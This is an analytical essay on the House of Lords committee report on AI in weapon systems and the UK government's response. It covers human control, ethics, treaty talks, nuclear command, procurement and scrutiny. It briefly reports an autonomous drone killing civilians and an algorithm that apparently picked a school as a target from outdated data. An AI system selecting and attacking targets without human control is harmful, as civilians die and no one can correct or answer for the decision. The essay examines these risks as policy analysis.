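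The committee also accepted that the right amount of control varies with the weapon, the mission and the setting, but it wanted some control at every stage, especially over targets. The ministry's wording could allow careful work at one stage to make up for a lack of control at another. The ministry considers humans involved wherever qualified people "exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit" what a system does. This is a weaker requirement than control, because people can influence a weapon without being able to stop it. For example, a programmer who writes a drone's target list has influenced it, and the ministry could decide that this was enough even if nobody watched the drone afterwards.

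The weaker requirement fits Phalanx more easily. Kenneth Payne told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that he could see no meaningful human control when a gun like this has to defend a ship at speed. He described the phrase "meaningful human control" as "the last trench-line" in a long retreat, after technology had pushed people out of the loop and then off it. The committee's recommendation can accommodate Phalanx only if limits set in advance count as control over its targets, in which case the committee and the ministry are closer than they appear. Otherwise, the navy would have to slow down a ship's last defence against a missile. The committee recognised that a minimum level of human control was hard to set and wanted the ministry to work one out. The ministry replied that it was still researching how best to put its approach into practice.

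### Cocksworth's case for human judgement

In *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God*, an essay for the Anglican magazine *The Living Church*, Cocksworth described the recommendation on control at every stage as critical. He explained that he had joined the committee with a moral position about the "distinctive dignity of humanity" and that the evidence had reinforced it. The essay dates from December 2023 or later, because he cites the published report and signs himself Dean of Windsor.

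Cocksworth begins with the teaching in Genesis that God made human beings in his image, which he takes to include the capacity to reason and, at best, to judge wisely. Machines compute, and he thinks it misleading to call this intelligence, because people may then assume that a weapon is competent to make judgements of life and death. He writes that projecting human features onto a machine is "only one step away from idolatry".

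He then borrows Kunkel's distinction between "reckoning" and "judgment", which comes from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Artificial systems can reckon, but judgment, as Cocksworth describes it, means seeing a situation whole, and it includes empathy, mercy and the freedom to do something other than what a program requires. Finally, he argues that acting responsibly means making judgments that other people can examine and hold one to account for. He believes human beings are called to do this, and that those who pass the task to something that is not human deny their own humanity. He concludes that meaningful human control is essential, but admits that applying it to each weapon is complex.

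Cocksworth's account of where human dignity comes from, the charge of idolatry, and his view that God will judge the judgements people make all depend on belief in God, but the distinction between calculating and judging does not. Courtney Bowman of Palantir drew much the same distinction for the committee in secular terms, saying that value judgements belong to moral human agents and that nobody understands how people make them well enough to program them into a system. The claim about responsibility does not need theology either. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed it, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and the ministry accepted it in its reply.

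Theology cannot settle what machines are able to do, either. Even if people received their judgement from God, engineers might still be able to build something with a similar power. In April 2023 Payne described tests in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, showed roughly a ten-year-old's grasp of what other people believe, though he did not say that it understood them as a person would. An argument based on what machines cannot perceive gets weaker as they improve. The argument from responsibility avoids this problem, because putting a machine on trial would achieve nothing however perceptive it became.

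Responsibility alone, however, does not show that a person should choose whom to attack. Lord Houghton, the former head of the armed forces, asked at the first hearing whether a commander could delegate a decision to a machine and remain liable if it turned out badly. If so, someone is always responsible, even when the machine makes the choice. Cocksworth therefore needs his earlier step about judgement, and mercy is the most persuasive part of it. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy conscript who is running away, and may decide not to. An engineer could program a drone to spare everyone who runs, but the drone would be following a rule, and no person would have considered that particular man and decided to spare him.

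### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Keith Dear of Fujitsu, a former intelligence officer, thought that withholding authority from machines could be wrong. He proposed measuring how people perform in particular combat scenarios, putting machines through the same scenarios, and comparing how often each attacked something that was not a lawful target (a false positive) or failed to recognise a real threat (a false negative). If the machine made fewer errors of both kinds, particularly under pressure, "it would be unethical not to delegate authority". He imagined a bereaved parent suing the ministry because a machine would have been less likely to make the mistake that killed their child.

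Dear saw this as an extension of what armies already do. Before an officer gives a subordinate authority, the army selects and trains that person, sets limits and checks performance. If the subordinate goes wrong, investigators ask whether someone should have noticed a problem earlier. Dear wanted commanders to answer similar questions about a machine's training data and orders. James Black of RAND Europe supported the comparison, noting that human soldiers get tired and angry, and that a small number commit war crimes.

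Hinds had responded to a similar argument a month earlier, when Fairfax compared autonomous weapons to self-driving cars. She said the claim that machines would do better because they feel no rage or fatigue "lacks empirical evidence", and that its supporters were comparing a bad human decision with a hypothetically good machine decision. This is a strong objection to handing over authority now, but not to Dear's plan, since his tests are meant to supply the evidence.

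The tests would be harder to run than he suggested. A simulator can score whether a machine recognised a tank, because the tester knows where the tanks are, but there is no agreed correct answer for a decision about proportionality. Hinds pointed out that the law examines how a commander reached such a decision as well as the result. A commander who weighed the known facts in good faith, as a reasonable commander would, may have acted lawfully even if the attack had terrible results. Payne noted that the law also combines a right to life with weighing how many people would die, and he saw no straightforward way to code that tension. Some machines, such as Payne's example of a swarm of 10,000 aircraft, have no human counterpart to measure them against.

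A lower error rate might also fail to save lives. Lubell recalled that precision weapons reduced the damage from individual strikes but also led armed forces to carry out attacks they would previously have had to call off. Suppose people mistakenly hit civilians in 2% of strikes and machines in 1%. If an army makes 1,000 strikes with people in charge, and 3,000 once machines make striking easier, mistaken strikes rise from 20 to 30. Dear's comparison also leaves out a person who decides with a machine's advice. If that combination makes fewer mistakes than either alone, his own principle is a reason to keep the person.

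Still, these replies do not fully answer the case he had in mind. For some narrow task, machines may one day cause fewer civilian deaths than people do, with or without advice, and without encouraging more attacks. Cocksworth would then have to explain why civilians should bear the extra risk of a human decision, which he does not do in the essay. One witness took a position between the two men. According to UK Parliament's transcript, this witness thought the law requires human control today because machines may make mistakes, not because a machine should never make the decision. On that view, people could relax this control as weapons became more reliable, whereas Cocksworth thinks it will always be necessary.

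Houghton was impatient with this kind of discussion. In the April 2024 debate he complained that some witnesses seemed to earn their living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into "an ethical challenge of Gordian complexity". He had declared advisory roles with three companies interested in military AI, and he urged the government not to let undue caution hold back progress. Yet he told the House of Lords that the need to preserve the pre-eminence of human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding. Reasoning from military practice, he had reached nearly the same conclusion as Cocksworth.

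His complaint is fair if it means that a commander needs usable instructions more than a theory of personhood. But Houghton also told the House that, where law or ethics limits an attack, a person will "nearly always" make the decision. Military experience can show how quickly a missile reaches a ship and whether a crew could respond in time, but deciding what else people may leave to a machine also requires judging how much weight to give saving lives, accountability and the chance of mercy.

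## Law, nuclear weapons, procurement and public consent

Rules on human control of British weapons would not bind other countries, and they would be hard to enforce at home if officials could not judge the software they bought. So the committee also made recommendations on international law, nuclear command, procurement and public scrutiny. The government agreed with much of this in principle, but often did not explain how or when it would act.

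### International rules

The committee called for "a swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and wanted the UK to lead. States would agree on what a weapon must do to comply with humanitarian law, with human moral agency at the centre, and would prohibit weapons that could not comply. Such an instrument can be a binding treaty or a non-binding statement of how existing law applies. The committee noted that both have advocates but did not choose between them, so it asked for less than the Red Cross, which wants binding rules.

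The Ministry of Defence replied that humanitarian law already provides "an effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". It named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the best place for talks and listed the UK's work there, including the draft articles that Cocksworth had asked about and a joint statement with 51 other states in May 2023. The UK had also joined a consensus that gave the CCW's expert group a stronger mandate, to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The ministry did not address the word "swift".

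When the House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, said that quick agreement on a legal instrument "would be a gift to our adversaries" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). He feared that states which ignore the law would use negotiations to restrict research by states that obey it. This worry is reasonable for treaties in general but weaker for the CCW, where decisions need consensus and the UK can block any text it dislikes. The Earl of Erroll, who shared Minto's worry, pointed out that some important military powers had never joined the ban on cluster munitions. He still supported that ban because unexploded bomblets do such harm after a war, so his example also shows that a country may give up a weapon its rivals keep.

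Earl Attlee pointed out that both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself keeps working when the link fails, and Attlee thought a country fighting for survival would have to use one unless a treaty forbade it. He also described how such a drone could make a mistake. In his example, an enemy armoured unit has parked its vehicles in a tight square in the open, without camouflage, and its crews are sitting round campfires some distance away. A competent officer who had read the intelligence reports would see that the unit had given up, but a drone might detect only a large group of tanks.

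In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). It was reportedly the first documented case in that war of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. The incident supports both Attlee's prediction that armies under pressure will use such weapons and the committee's view that rules are urgent.

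The change of government in 2024 barely changed the British position. In November 2025 an MP or peer asked whether the Foreign Office supported negotiations for a treaty in 2027. Stephen Doughty, the minister, answered that the CCW was the right forum because it includes states with different interests and works by consensus, which makes its conclusions most effective. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), backed the expert group's mandate and took no position on a treaty. In a paper for the CCW that month, the United Kingdom (2025) said the group's best chance of fulfilling the mandate was its "rolling text", a draft that diplomats revise as talks proceed.

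The group finished its work in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text that defines these weapons. A transcript from the United Nations (2026) confirms that the group adopted its final report by consensus. In 2024 ministers had refused to adopt a definition at home, partly because they feared it would lead to a treaty. The September text was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and the UK could have blocked it but did not.

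In October an MP asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), cited three efforts, none of which creates binding rules: a UN resolution the UK had co-sponsored, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO.

On 21 November 2026, at the end of a review conference in Geneva, the CCW's 128 member states gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the compromise to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland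 and four other states led the campaign for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", and the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. By the committee's standard, the delay matters more than the form of the instrument. If the experts keep to their timetable, states will have a draft five years after the committee asked for a swift agreement. Doughty was right that rules accepted by the major powers would matter more, but the need for consensus also allows any of those powers to delay them.

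### AI in nuclear command

In its firmest request for a ban, the committee asked the government to "lead international efforts to achieve a prohibition" on AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their forces.

Lord Lisvane, the chair, conceded in the debate that AI could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and protect networks against cyberattack. The committee thought the dangers greater. A warning system that had learned from past tests to recognise missile launches might report an attack with high confidence, and a frightened leader might take this statistical correlation as fact. An enemy might also have broken into the system or corrupted its training data. Fast systems could lead each side to expect the other to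 decide within minutes and feel it must do the same. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness warned that shorter decision times could increase tension and misunderstanding between nuclear states. Lisvane told Army Technology that the committee was "very clear" about the risk of escalation if leaders left decisions to AI.

The government promised to maintain human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This promise leaves any decision to use the weapons with people, but it does not keep AI out of the systems that inform them. A prime minister would still have political control even if software had supplied all the information about an incoming attack. The government did not agree to seek a ban, but said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make the same promise. Minto repeated that appeal in April.

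Lisvane objected that the reply did not commit the government to removing AI entirely. His concern is justified, but a complete ban might go too far because it would also cover software that only looks for intruders on a network. In the debate, Lord Stevens of Birmingham mentioned Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Erroll recalled a similar false alarm on the American side and thought AI might have spotted the mistake sooner, or might have made it worse. A narrower ban, on using AI to declare that an attack is under way or to recommend a launch, would address the committee's main fear and still allow most defensive uses. The government did not offer this either, and the Foreign Office's October 2026 list of its work on military AI does not mention nuclear weapons.

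### Buying and testing software

The committee heard widespread concern about how the MoD buys equipment. Lisvane told the House that witnesses had found the process too bureaucratic and lacking in accountability, with too little expertise in software and data. Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, said the ministry was "totally at home" buying hardware from companies such as BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, but AI was a different business.

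Software for recognising tanks may change every few weeks, whereas a naval gun that has passed its trials stays much the same until somebody rebuilds it. An update that helps the software find camouflaged vehicles may also make it mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank. Even if the supplier changes nothing, the enemy may start painting its vehicles differently, and last year's trial results will no longer apply. The buyer therefore needs to be able to inspect the training data, repeat the tests and make the supplier correct faults for as long as the weapon is in service. It also needs staff who can understand the results.

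The committee wanted an independent group of experienced executives to overhaul how the ministry buys AI. The group would recommend how to set clear criteria for each system in advance and how to enforce them after deployment, including through regular independent audits. The committee also found that the ministry paid around half what commercial employers offered, and suggested new pay scales or secondments from industry.

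In reply, the ministry described Commercial X, a unit that was trying to speed up purchasing and work with smaller firms. It said it would consider an independent body, look at requiring suppliers to be more open about their models, and appoint someone to lead on AI skills. It did not promise regular audits. According to UK Parliament, the ministry's witnesses had said at the September 2023 hearing that the average project took a year less than it had two years earlier. This was an improvement, but buying software faster does not help officials tell whether it works.

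Ministers also resisted publishing an annual figure for spending on AI in defence. They argued that AI is part of larger systems, and that separating its cost would be like putting a price on the AI in a smartphone. Stevens agreed. Yet two months later Minto told the House that the ministry had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the previous financial year and £115 million over three years. He put wider spending at about £400 million. Even a rough figure like this last one would have let Parliament follow the trend if it were published every year.

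The committee accepted that it may be impossible to test a weapon in every situation it could meet. It asked for testing standards covering data quality, how people and machines work together, and how well a system resists interference. The government agreed that testing must be rigorous and said it would update its existing methods where necessary, but it did not say when new standards would appear. It also accepted that a change in where or how a system operates may require retraining and new tests.

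The committee wanted the government to show Parliament that it could carry out Article 36 reviews of weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds that would trigger a new review. The ministry said a new review would be appropriate when an update makes "material changes to the nature" of a weapon, but it did not define a material change. A threshold for the tank-recognition software might require a new review whenever it learned a new type of target, or whenever its error rate on a standard set of images rose above a fixed level. Without such thresholds, the engineers who wrote an update may decide whether the lawyers need to see it.

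The ministry had promised to publish its rulebook on dependable AI in early 2024, and did so that November as Joint Service Publication 936. The rulebook makes named senior officers responsible for AI across the department and turns the five ethical principles into instructions, as Lincoln had told Cocksworth it would. However, it is an internal document and does not provide the independent auditing that the committee wanted.

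Investment has grown quickly since then. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set a target of 2027 for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, commanders and weapons. The later Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets the UK train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. This is progress, because the committee had complained that real-world data was scarce and had recommended sharing it with allies. But software trained on data from one war may perform badly in another, and the data must be current. Cole and Wilkinson describe an American strike on a school during the Iran war that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people checking it did not catch the mistake.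 Cole and Wilkinson urge the government to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it uses military AI, much as the committee had three years before.

### Parliament, the public and the ethics panel

The committee thought the use of AI in weapons needed "democratic endorsement". According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, this would include greater public understanding, a larger role for Parliament in decisions, and lasting public confidence. In its recommendations, the committee asked ministers to give Parliament enough time and information to examine the policy and not to use secrecy to avoid accountability, though it did not call for a vote on each weapon.

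The government described accountability to Parliament as "of paramount importance" and pointed to the evidence and private briefings it had given the inquiry. Lisvane replied that the government had made no apparent effort to show how accountability would work. Erroll doubted that Parliament could keep up, since "we are no good at scrutinising at high speed". He was probably right about individual software updates, but Parliament could still examine the rules for testing them, which change more slowly.

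The ministry said that public consultations and polls were not widespread practice in defence, and it preferred to hear from academics, campaign groups and its own advisers. This was the existing arrangement, which the committee had asked it to change. Lord Holmes of Richmond offered the handling of in vitro fertilisation as a model. He said the procedure had once sounded like science fiction, and people came to accept it partly because Mary Warnock's commission engaged the public before the law was settled. Some weapons programmes must stay secret, but the ministry could discuss which kinds of decision it is willing to give a machine without revealing how a missile works.

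The ministry conceded more on its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The committee had found that the ministry's practice did not match its claims about transparency and challenge. It asked for the panel's membership, agendas and minutes, and for an annual report. It also wanted the panel to examine ethics in armed conflict and in autonomous weapons. By the April debate the ministry had published the panel's membership, its terms of reference and the minutes of all six meetings, but was still considering regular reports.

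On the wider role, the ministry said the panel's terms already covered weapons because they refer to "the full span" of policy on ethical AI. But the panel was not asked about the 2022 policy on lethal autonomous weapons and took no part in making it. The panel may give frank advice, and at its September 2023 meeting it considered how three current research projects had applied the principles. But its chair was the ministry's second permanent secretary, and outsiders would have more reason to trust the panel if someone from outside the ministry ran it.

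Mitchell had pushed for a formal way of keeping the report up to date, and complained that the government ignored him. When the House of Commons Defence Committee studied military AI in 2024, it concentrated on the country's capacity to develop and use the technology. According to Parallel Parliament, Emma Lewell-Buck said when she presented the findings in January 2025 that the committee had not focused on ethics because the Lords had already examined the subject in depth. By then the Lords committee had dissolved and could not press the government on the recommendations it had left open.

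### Caution and military advantage

The House debated the report for under two hours on a Friday afternoon. Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers so far" and welcomed several of its commitments, including plans to license the operators of military AI. Mitchell called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reported that critics outside Parliament thought ministers had failed to engage with other ethical views and had merely confirmed their existing plans.

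The Bishop of Newcastle told the House that Cocksworth was present and that she hoped he would not mind her speaking on his behalf. She began with the Christian idea of a just war, which requires soldiers to fight by just means as well as for a just cause. She said AI opens up military practices that "cannot be refused", and the report does say "proceed". She feared that people would pass the moral burden to a system with no moral capacity. She cited a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets, and an intelligence officer's remark that the machine "did it coldly" and that this had made it easier.

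Her remedy was to name the values of a good military culture and build them into the design and command of weapons. This is in slight tension with Cocksworth's view that judgement and mercy belong to people, because if engineers can translate restraint into software, a machine can apply it. She partly avoided the problem by insisting that a human being must remain responsible for each action.

Stevens thought the message to the Royal Navy should be to "continue to proceed with speed". He wanted a larger fleet and saw AI as a way to get more out of the Navy's existing ships, for example by hunting mines without a crew or ranking incoming missiles by the threat they pose. He said some people in defence were too anxious about risk in peacetime trials, and asked Parliament to tolerate more risk in those trials. Lord Hamilton of Epsom had worried that the committee might be "somewhat Luddite",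 and was relieved that it accepted the need for AI. He had signed the report but was certain that states would not agree to tighten humanitarian law.

Drone Wars UK, which opposes these weapons, had objected to the committee's membership because it was drawn from the political and military establishment. The group considered "proceed with caution" a fair summary of the committee's recommendations. That advice is a problem for opponents of these weapons because the committee was still advising the ministry to proceed.

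Stevens's case is strongest at sea, the setting he discussed, where a crew may have seconds to stop a missile and there are often few civilians nearby. Even there, a navy can take more risks in trials and still insist on strict tests before it sends a weapon into action. Most of what the committee asked for concerned the stage before deployment. Sailors may die if a better defence is delayed, but a weapon may also fail in combat because nobody retested it after an update.

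Minto, closing for the government, accepted the advice to proceed with caution and said that the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a weapon's life, "not a definition or document". Lisvane thanked him for the positive announcements and said that they would have to agree to disagree on some issues, at least for now.
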